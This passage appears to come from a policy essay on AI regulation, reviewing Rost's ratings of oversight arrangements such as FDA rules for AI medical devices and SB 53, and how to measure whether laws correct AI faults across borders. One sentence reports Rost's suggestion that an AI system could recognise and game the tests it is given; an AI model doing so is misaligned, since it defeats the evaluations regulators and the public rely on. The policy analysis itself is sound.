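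Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments, on six questions such as accountability. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI as "strong" on accountability, because the agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can recall it. That supports combining expertise with legal power. Rost also suggests that disclosure stops working as a remedy once an AI system can recognise and game the tests it is given, which would be a serious problem for a law like SB 53 that relies mostly on disclosure. But one person made all 36 ratings, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses, partly because the arrangements for the most capable systems may also be the worst designed.

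Tran found a similar gap in international statistics, which describe countries' resources but mostly don't measure whether governments correct their mistakes. Measuring this for AI law would mean tracking individual faults to see who found them, how long they took to fix and whether a legal duty led to the fix.

Even good data of that kind would be hard to compare across borders, because the leading developers sell much the same models everywhere. If a European rule makes a company fix a safeguard, users in Britain may get the fix too, and harm there could fall without a British law. A simple comparison of harm in the two places would then make the European law look useless, even though it had protected people in both.
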